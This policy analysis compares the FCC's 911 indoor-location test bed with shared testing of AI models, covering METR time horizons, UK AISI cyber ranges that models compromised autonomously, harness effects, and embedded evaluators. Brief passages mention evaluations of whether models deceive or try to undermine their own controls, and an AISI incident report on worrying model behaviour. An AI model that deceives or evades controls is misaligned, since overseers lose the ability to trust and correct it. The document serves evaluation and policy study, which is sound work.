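The test probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so it left out the easy questions that all five could answer. The test also has only 136 families, so even a perfect strict score would support only a success rate of at least about 97.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming the families are independent.

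Small error rates add up when a system does a job in steps. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, a job of 20 independent steps comes out right about two times in three. The pⁿ formula for the test also gives this result, with p as the success rate of each step and n as the number of steps.

### Time horizons and the 50 percent mark

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI agents handle longer tasks. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

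METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

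METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour.

A 50 percent success rate is a sensible point for comparing models, because successes and failures are both plentiful there and the estimate is steadier than at the extremes. It would be far too low as a safety standard, since the agent gets the work wrong half the time. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent, which are much shorter. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's results.

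METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two published points gives a rough estimate. Going from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 and cuts the task length by a factor of 5.5. At the same slope, odds of 99:1 would cut the 50 percent length by a factor of about 280, to roughly half a minute.

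That extrapolation is shaky, and so are parts of the published curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. GPT-5's 80 percent figure lies in the range where difficulty barely changes with length. A rule requiring, say, a 20-minute horizon at 80 percent success would set its threshold where the measure is worst at distinguishing between models.

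Estimates of long horizons have a different weakness, because there are few long tasks to base them on. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 two months later was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since moved to its harder set of tasks, but the human times remain a source of error. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

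The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. On that evidence, the 50 percent horizon for real research at OpenAI is a few hours, not a full day.

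At 80 percent success the gap appears even wider. Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) compared the companies' internal figures with horizons he estimated for the same models from benchmark scores. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September he estimated 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must be about 12 minutes.

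Naam's benchmark horizons are reconstructions, not METR measurements, and he acknowledges that some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if he overstates the gap tenfold, the internal horizon would still be several times shorter than the benchmark horizon. A hospital or bank that needs an 80 percent success rate, let alone 99, would have to test the agent on a sample of its own work.

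## How the 911 test bed was built and run

A mobile carrier cannot test its location technology in every building a customer might call from, whereas a hospital can try out an AI agent on a sample of its own work. The FCC asked an advisory council, the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), whether carriers should sample indoor locations in each county. The council replied in June 2012 that this would not be practical, and the cost of its own trial later that year supports that answer. CSRIC's *Indoor Location Test Bed Report* (2013) puts the cost of testing three products in one region at $240,000. At that rate, a similar trial in each of the roughly 3,100 US counties would cost about $750 million.

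The council recommended testing in a few representative places instead. The FCC later based its compliance system on this idea, so a carrier's claim that it meets the rules in Ohio can depend on tests in San Francisco.

### The 2012 trial

The group that ran the trial included public safety officials, carriers and location vendors. Its two chairs came from APCO and Verizon. According to GPS World's *Setting Standards for Indoor Position*, the three parties had slightly different goals, and their agreement made the group's reports more credible.

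Vendors had no say in choosing the buildings, and the group kept the exact test points confidential. A vendor that knew the points could have tuned its system for them, for example by placing radio beacons nearby. A professional surveyor measured the position of each point to within 1 centimetre horizontally and 2 centimetres vertically. The testers planned at least 100 calls per product from each point, and compared the first position returned with the surveyed one.

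| Area type | Buildings | Test points |
|---|---|---|
| Dense urban | 6 | 29 |
| Urban | 5 | 23 |
| Suburban | 6 | 19 |
| Rural | 2 | 4 |

The urban buildings included a baseball stadium, a convention centre with large underground halls, and a masonry courthouse built before 1906. The products did slightly better in the dense urban buildings than in the urban ones, so the particular building can matter more than the type of area.

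The rural sample was much weaker. The group had picked an area with few cell sites, to imitate remote countryside, but found hardly any usable buildings there. Both buildings it used were metal-roofed riding stables in Hollister. Hundreds of calls from four points in two stables reveal little about farmhouses, just as repeated runs of one task reveal little about an AI model's other abilities.

Even so, in 2019 the FCC used the rural results to answer Google's request for more rural testing of height. It replied that NextNav had been within 3 metres on 80 percent of calls in the 2012 trial, which had covered rural areas. But the stables have only one storey. The agency's better argument, in the same passage, was that most rural buildings have only one or two storeys, so finding the right floor is rarely difficult.

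Getting into buildings was one of the hardest parts of the trial. Owners had to agree, and the group once made ten follow-up calls before reaching someone who could give permission. Several owners wanted to be covered by the testers' insurance, and one allowed the tests only if nobody asked again. Each building took between 8 and 16 hours to visit, survey and test. CSRIC suggested paying owners a daily fee in future.

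Seven vendors began the process, but only NextNav, Polaris and Qualcomm finished. The group said only that the other four left for "a variety of reasons". It advised allowing at least six months to prepare a trial, and estimated that fully connecting a new product to a carrier's network could take more than a year.

### From one region to six, and back to two

In June 2014 a successor group at CSRIC published a specification for a permanent test bed, covering its methods, management, funding and logistics. It recommended permanent sites in six cities. The group intended the test bed for experimental testing and did not consider whether carriers could use the results to prove compliance.

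The carriers, APCO and NENA added that use in their Roadmap five months later. They promised to open a test bed by November 2015 and to treat all technologies alike in it. The FCC accepted the plan, and CTIA set up a non-profit company, 9-1-1 Location Technologies Test Bed LLC, for the national carriers.

The six cities were San Francisco, Chicago, Atlanta, Denver, Philadelphia and New York (Manhattan). The list came from the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body. Each city represents others with similar buildings, terrain and climate. For example, Denver represents Salt Lake City and Albuquerque, and Philadelphia represents Boston and Washington.

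The tests never covered all six cities. In its February 2017 *Test Bed and Monitoring Regions Definition and Methodology*, the standards body ATIS recommended indoor testing only in San Francisco and Atlanta, because of cost and efficiency. Carriers still collect records of real 911 calls in all six cities and their surroundings, 61 counties in total, and score them using the test results for the same type of area. They therefore score a call from a Manhattan high-rise using results from the centres of San Francisco and Atlanta.

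ATIS chose Atlanta over Philadelphia because Atlanta looks more like a typical American city and San Francisco already supplied a very dense centre. But the two cities left Manhattan's population density, 2.75 times San Francisco's, untested. ATIS also warned against applying results from California's wooden suburbs to regions that build in brick, though Atlanta's eastern building methods help with that problem. The organisers later added Chicago for the height tests, so they did not think two cities were enough for every technology.

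The first two rounds of testing took place in Atlanta and San Francisco, before any height testing. Urgent Communications' *911 location-accuracy program set for third stage* reported that methods using Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals looked most promising for locating callers inside buildings in dense urban areas.

### The FCC's conditions for a valid result

The FCC set three conditions that a test had to meet before a carrier could use it to show compliance:

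- The tests had to take place in representative indoor settings, covering dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas.
- They had to measure location accuracy, the time taken to find a position, and yield, which is the agency's measure of reliability.
- The carrier had to test the same technology that it would deploy, set up as it would be in the carrier's network.

The last condition stops a carrier from passing with an expensive product and then installing a cheaper one. The carrier must also update its certificate of compliance after any change that makes the old test results unrepresentative.

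Some of the 2012 equipment would not have met this condition. NextNav's receiver was a separate sleeve attached to a smartphone, and the testers weakened its signal by 2 decibels to imitate a version built into the phone. Such a result helps in judging what a technology might achieve, but it cannot show how a carrier's service performs.

### Choosing the places and the phones

ATIS recommended listing 30 candidate buildings in each region and testing at least 20 of them in each round. The test points had to include low, middle and high floors, and both sealed and unsealed buildings, because the pressure sensors that measure height may behave differently in each. They also had to cover neighbourhoods with plenty of Wi-Fi and neighbourhoods with little. ATIS thought Wi-Fi coverage might vary with income, so it included richer and poorer districts. It warned against biased choices of test points,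 such as using only coffee shops.

When ATIS drew the Atlanta areas, it left out districts that people could reasonably describe as either urban or suburban. This keeps the categories distinct, but callers live in those districts too, and carriers must still assign their calls to one type.

Location products that rely on Wi-Fi created another problem because many of them learn from use. Each test call can improve the product's map of nearby signals, so the hundredth call from a point may be located more accurately than a real caller's first. ATIS advised testers to turn off the learning if they could, or otherwise to test each building quickly in a single session. They could also compare the first 25 positions from a point with the last 25. If the later ones were more accurate, the product was probably learning from the test.

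The 2018 height round was much larger than the original trial. According to NPSTC, it covered 48 buildings and 312 test points, and 30 phones of 12 models produced more than 100,000 height estimates. That is an average of at least 320 estimates per point.

The test bed's administrator picked the phones, so neither vendor could choose models with unusually good sensors. The FCC reported that the administrator aimed for variety in sensor makers, age and typical use, and that all the phones were ordinary models on sale to the public. But the vendors' apps did not run on older phones, so every model had come out after mid-2016, and none of the six that Polaris tested was an iPhone.

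### Accuracy, time and yield

Testers judge accuracy by the first position the product delivers after the call begins. They measure the time to a fix from when the caller presses "send" until the position reaches the carrier's location centre.

The definition of yield changed. In CSRIC's *Indoor Location Accuracy Report* (2012), it was the share of valid location requests that produced a position. In the trial that followed, it was the share of all attempted calls that produced one, even if it took longer than 30 seconds. Under both definitions, a position counted even if it was wrong.

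The FCC defines yield as the number of test calls that deliver a location meeting the accuracy requirement, divided by the number of calls that successfully connect to the test network. The agency left out calls that never connect because CSRIC's testers had found such failures hard to avoid indoors. A carrier may also exclude calls that drop or disconnect in 10 seconds or less, but it must remove them from both the numerator and the denominator. That is stricter than the older outdoor rule, which lets a carrier still count short calls that succeeded.

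An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose testers attempt 1,000 calls. Of these, 950 connect, 900 produce a position, and 700 of the positions are within 50 metres. Of the 950 calls that connect, 30 cut off within 10 seconds, and 10 of those 30 had already produced an accurate position.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 trial: any position, out of all attempts | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
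| FCC: accurate positions, out of connected calls | 700 ÷ 950 | 74% |
| FCC, leaving out the short calls | 690 ÷ 920 | 75% |
| ATIS worked example: accurate positions, out of calls that produced one | 700 ÷ 900 | 78% |

The ATIS calculation works well for scoring real calls by the method that located them. If satellites fail on a call and Wi-Fi finds the caller, the records list that call under Wi-Fi. Counting the failure against satellites too would penalise the carrier twice. But the ATIS figure can be very misleading as a measure of a product on its own. A product that located only 100 of the 950 connected callers, all accurately, would score 100 percent by the ATIS method and 11 percent by the FCC's.

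Because each type of area had its own yield, a carrier could not use good suburban results to hide bad ones in city centres, at least within the test bed.

### How neutral the test bed was

In 2012 the main risk was that vendors would influence tests of their own products. The working group hired an outside firm, TechnoCom, after comparing more than four candidates. Vendors and carriers shared the cost so that nobody would have too much influence, and each signed its own contract with TechnoCom. Every contract had the same technical terms, which no company could change without the whole group's agreement. Only TechnoCom could write its test report, and the subgroup that directed TechnoCom had no members from the technology companies.

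TechnoCom was not fully separate from the working group or the vendors. One of its employees is on the group's list of members. In February and March 2013, as the group was finishing its report, TechnoCom also ran private tests for TruePosition, a vendor that had left the shared trial, according to NPSTC's *Indoor 911 Location Accuracy Tests Indicate TruePosition Technology Meets FCC Proposal*. Some overlap was likely because few firms can do this work, and the public safety members were satisfied that the shared trial was unbiased. Still, TechnoCom was scoring companies that might later become its clients.

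The permanent test bed changed who was in charge. According to NextNav's *Summary of 'Report on Stage Z'* (2020), CTIA's company selected a firm called FES as the independent administrator to carry out the tests, and ATIS as programme manager. ATIS wrote the guidelines for choosing buildings and test points and oversaw FES's work. A committee with members from the national carriers, APCO and NENA advised the company.

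Public safety groups therefore had input, but the carriers' trade association owned the company and chose the tester. Carrier employees also held leading roles in the standards work. When ATIS approved its 2017 method, employees of Sprint and AT&T led the subcommittee that wrote it, and a Verizon employee chaired the forum above it, with a NENA representative as first vice-chair. The carriers running the tests were also bound by the rules, and in 2018 they had to use the results to propose their own height limit.

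The published figures don't suggest that the carriers distorted the measurements. The carriers wanted a limit of 5 metres, yet the report they submitted showed that NextNav's product was far more accurate. Polaris, which had the worse score, wrote that there was "no reason to question" the numbers for what the testers had measured.

Both vendors objected to other parts of the report. NextNav called some conclusions speculative, including the finding that phone sensors caused most of the error. Polaris complained of factual errors and misleading side-by-side comparisons, and said the test bed's instructions had kept it from using its sensor correction. A test administrator can affect the outcome by deciding which features a product may use, even if it measures every call honestly.

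Another weakness was that only two vendors, NextNav and Polaris, took part in 2018, and both measured height with pressure sensors. The test bed's report acknowledged that a reliable limit was hard to identify from two vendors. Products that find height mainly from Wi-Fi signals were not ready, so the carriers had no results for the approach that phone makers were developing.

### Who could see the results

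After the 2012 trial, TechnoCom, the vendors it had tested and the participating carriers received the raw data, while everyone else received a summary. CSRIC explained that companies would not have taken part unless they could protect their proprietary information.

In 2015 the FCC kept much the same arrangement. It did not require carriers to publish detailed results for products the administrator had certified, because it considered the certificate sufficient notice that a product met its measures. A call centre could learn that a product had passed, but not necessarily how narrowly, or in which kinds of building it had done worst.

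Smaller carriers were particularly interested in the data because many had no service near the test sites, and they feared having to pay for tests of their own. The FCC told the administrator to give them the same data as the participating carriers, under the same confidentiality terms, so that they could decide which technologies to use.

Two years later, ATIS described a narrower arrangement in which a smaller carrier would receive summary results for the technologies it had already deployed. Those results are enough to calculate compliance, but they don't help a carrier choose between products it hasn't bought. If a small carrier used a technology that nobody had tested and had no service in either test region, ATIS expected it to hire an independent tester and follow the same methods.

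Protecting a product's design is a good reason for secrecy, but it does not justify hiding the scores, because a figure such as "80 percent of calls within 4.8 metres" reveals little about how a product works. The reports on the 2012 and 2018 rounds gave scores for named products, including poor ones, and vendors still entered. The greater harm to a vendor is commercial, since scores show customers and competitors where its product is weak, but carriers and call centres need that information.

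### Google's confidential round

Google was the only company to apply for the next round of height tests, Stage Za, which ran in 2019. Its Emergency Location Service is part of the Android operating system and runs on about 99 percent of active Android phones. It uses the same location source as most Android apps, so it needs no special hardware or separate download. A carrier could therefore adopt it for far more phones than a product that needed a new beacon network.

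CTIA sent the report to the FCC on 29 April 2020, five months after the agency adopted the 3-metre limit. It asked the agency to keep the report confidential, but it published a short summary. Google's service came within 3 metres on more than half of the calls, and on more than the required 80 percent in one of the four types of area. CTIA added that no commercial product had yet been shown to meet the limit in every region and type of area, according to The Industry Council's *Z-Axis* (2020).

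The summary's "more than half" could describe a product that narrowly misses the limit or one that misses it by a lot. If errors follow a bell curve, a product that is within 3 metres on 51 percent of calls is within about 5.6 metres on 80 percent of them. A product that is within 3 metres on 79 percent of calls is within about 3.1 metres on 80 percent, just over the limit.

The test bed based its request on Google's statement that the report contained "proprietary and commercially sensitive information". The emergency telephone authority in Boulder, Colorado, asked the FCC to release the report, arguing among other things that Google did not usually treat its accuracy results as secret. Google and the test bed opposed this, and on 25 June the FCC's public safety bureau ruled in their favour.

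The missing details mattered because T-Mobile was asking the FCC to accept a slower schedule that relied on height estimates from the makers of phone operating systems. The plan would have required 3-metre accuracy for 50 percent of test calls in 2021, 70 percent in 2023 and 80 percent in 2025, in return for covering the whole country from the start. Google's result seemed to meet the 2021 target, but nobody outside the confidential process could judge how close the service was to the 2023 and 2025 targets, or whether it did worst among high-rise buildings. The FCC had the full report, and three weeks after the ruling it reaffirmed its existing requirements for the largest markets.

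Vendors were also making claims from private tests. In February 2020 Polaris told the FCC that it had achieved errors below 2 metres in "several non-public test environments", according to RCR Wireless. A shared test bed should make such claims unnecessary, but if its results are confidential, outsiders can check them no more easily than those of private tests. Even under the FCC's 2025 proposal to share test data with the national public safety groups, a local body like Boulder's would have to rely on one of those groups to examine the results.

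## Shared test beds for AI models

In the United States and Europe, no general-purpose AI model has to pass a common test before its developer releases it. Companies mostly test their models privately against their own capability thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. Anterola and colleagues therefore want any common threshold to come with a shared measurement procedure, like the one the 911 test bed provided for location products. Government institutes now run some shared tests, and since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

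### The government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, often before release. It comes closest of all the public testers to running a test bed, because it has tested models from several companies on the same simulated networks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress has not required developers to submit their models to CAISI. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-release tests by CAISI and AISI have found safety problems, which developers then fixed. CAISI can also test models that anyone can download without asking the developer's permission. In September 2025 it ran three such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on the same 19 AI benchmarks.

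National institutes have also tested models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises included more countries and covered AI agents. The institutes use these exercises to compare testing methods, so no model passes or fails.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able since August 2026 to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it, demand access to the model, and fine the developer. In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of work on tests for dangerous abilities.

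| Tester | Who runs and pays for it | Can it require a company to take part? | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | No | Reports on named models |
| CAISI | US government | No, but it can test downloadable models | Reports on some models |
| Joint exercises | The participating governments | No | Reports mainly about methods |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models sold in the EU | What the Commission publishes, subject to confidentiality rules |

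None of the four depends on AI companies for money, whereas the carriers' trade association owned the permanent 911 test bed. But AISI and CAISI depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and a company that disliked its results could stop cooperating.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI at first adapted public hacking puzzles, each a single isolated problem. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. AISI then moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack in many stages.

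The 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used as their main cyber test is an AISI range named The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version of the same model finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also became the first model to beat a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

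The rise from three to six successes in ten attempts may be partly due to chance. Two models that both succeed 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. Ten attempts are therefore too few to show that a model has improved, though they are enough to show that it can do something.

In another exercise, AISI ran seven models on both an existing range and a new one, for 122 runs in total. This is a good way to introduce a new range, because comparing the same models' results on both shows whether the new one is harder. During the exercise, AISI also saw model behaviour that worried it enough to publish an incident report.

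Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one.

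AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
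| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

### How the test conditions affected the result

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the long list of caveats that AISI published with the result. Some conditions made success more likely than in a real attack, and others made it less likely.

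| Condition | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Higher than a public user would get |
| The range had automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Higher |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates | Higher |
| A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended | Higher |
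| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems | Unclear, since a simple network has fewer weak points but is also easier to understand |
| Nobody guided the models, and AISI did not look for the best tools or budget | Lower |

Twelve successes in twelve runs support a true success rate of at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But this is the rate on one network under these conditions, and repeated runs of one task are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against other companies.

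The result therefore supports a Critical rating unevenly. One way to meet OpenAI's definition is to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and one simulated network is weak evidence that a model can do that. The other way is to devise new strategies from only a general goal. Zero Energy tested this much more directly, because the models received only an objective and did security research of a kind AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The largest gap is still the lack of defenders, since a security team would have hours to notice an intruder.

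The setup error shows why a threshold rule should specify in advance how to treat results from a faulty test. If testers discover a fault after a model has crossed a capability threshold, it is safer to treat the threshold as crossed until a corrected test shows otherwise. If the model had not in fact crossed it, the result is a few weeks of unnecessary safeguards. For a reliability threshold, the presumption should be reversed, so a product that passed because of a faulty test should lose its pass until it passes a sound one.

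Zero Energy has also lost much of its value for ranking models. Any stronger successor will score 100 percent too, so testers will be able to compare only speed and cost. The 911 test bed did not have this problem because it measured error as a distance, which a better product could always reduce.

### One model, several scores

Testers have to connect a model to software that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it stops. That software can greatly change the model's score.

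ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like settings without instructions. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 percent on the standard setup, which is higher than Astra's score on that setup but lower than its score on the adapted one. A rule that took effect at 80 percent would apply to Astra only if the adapted setup were used.

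Hacking tests have the same problem. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported that adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI has warned that its tests may slightly understate what downloadable models can do, because it had not tuned its setup for them.

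A rule can deal with this by naming the test setup, which should depend on the kind of threshold. A capability threshold needs the strongest setup that testers can reasonably build, because an attacker will pick whatever software works best. A reliability threshold needs the exact version that will be used, such as the software a hospital's supplier installs. The standard setup is best for comparing models, which neither kind of threshold requires.

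The choice of test matters as much as the setup. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its completed runs on Zero Energy, but it solved only 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent) in a private set by the security firm Irregular. It solved none at the highest difficulty level. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy but solved 34 of the same challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these figures from work the firm did with OpenAI.

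Between the two models, the score on Irregular's set rose from 15 to 38 percent, while the score on Zero Energy went from no success to complete success. A pass-or-fail test, such as whether a model can compromise a network, gives a rule a clear threshold but doesn't show when models are approaching it. A graded set of challenges does. A regulator would want both, and the graded set would need to include tasks that no current model can do.

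### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually get a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late because companies use their models internally long before releasing them. Risks also depend on how well a company monitors that internal use, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. According to Apollo, a test of the final version could not have caught the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face because it arose much earlier in development.

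On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside large banks. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms.

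A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and a waiting period for people who move between the company and an assessor. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
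|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to an employee's | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it handles them | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors | Public reports, which may explain the limits on the work |
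| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Findings for the company and the public |

The details of the two OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not met the pledge, though he thought the partners credible and their investigations valuable. He also said the pilot might satisfy a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside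 auditors or evaluators.

Wide access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, which bears directly on one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

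That reason is serious because details of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. METR also had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. When Google's height results stayed confidential, outsiders got only a short summary from the carriers' trade association. Readers of METR's report know who reached the conclusion and where evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusion on trust.

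An embedded evaluator also differs from a test bed because it studies its own questions at one company, so its findings don't measure competing models on one scale. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could ask both companies the same questions, though it has less access at OpenAI.

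### The proposal for regular audits

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in January 2026. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out the top two levels, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

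Several of these recommendations would have improved the 911 test bed. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers. Financial ties would be public. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and every vendor in the 2012 location trial signed a contract with the same technical terms for much the same reason. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report when the public version was redacted. A separate body would oversee the auditors.

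The proposal leaves open who should pay. It calls for urgently exploring alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor. Some of the people who wrote it work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably carry out the audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

Auditors also need a standard to check against, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that most risk management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose models. Until there are common thresholds, an auditor can mainly confirm that a company followed its own rules.

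### The FCC's conditions applied to AI

The FCC accepted a location test only if it used representative settings, measured accuracy, speed and yield, and covered the technology the carrier would deploy.

The biggest weakness of AI tests is that their settings are unrepresentative. The Last Ones is small and poorly defended. Zero Energy is hardened but has no defenders, and it runs entirely on-premises, while AISI notes that few organisations still have such a network. Testing on more networks would be slow, because showing that a model can compromise at least 80 percent of similar networks would require it to compromise 14 different networks without a failure. At five months per network, that would take one team almost six years. A realistic test for biological weapons would itself be dangerous, so testers have to rely on written questions and small trials.

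AISI does well on measurement. It reported success, time and cost for each model, which correspond roughly to the FCC's three measures. The exception is its use of "completed run", which leaves unfinished runs out of GPT-6 Astra's result of 11 successes. The FCC's older rules similarly let a carrier drop short calls that had produced no position. Leaving out such cases raises the success rate, which errs on the side of caution for a capability threshold but would make a product look more reliable than it is when it had to meet a reliability threshold.

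AISI's Zero Energy test would fail the condition about deployed technology because it used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect public use. Testing without safeguards was the right way to measure a dangerous ability, because criminals may get around the safeguards or steal the model. But a regulator would need another test with the safeguards on to judge whether the released product is safe enough. The FCC also made carriers update their certificates after changes that made old results unrepresentative. AI developers release new versions every few months, so a similar rule could require them to update their certificates often.

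### Keeping the test secret

The 2012 location testers had to keep only their exact test points secret. They could openly describe the cities, building types and method, and a later round could use different rooms. Secrecy matters more in AI testing and is harder to maintain.

A published test can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then memorize the answers. OpenAI built a new version of one hacking benchmark for Astra because of this risk. Publishing a report on a test can also affect later results. AISI published a technical account of Zero Energy and expects to test other companies' models in future. Those models may have been trained on descriptions of how the Astra models succeeded. If so, their results will not be fully comparable with Astra's. When a test covers weapons, publishing the questions could also help the people the threshold is meant to stop.

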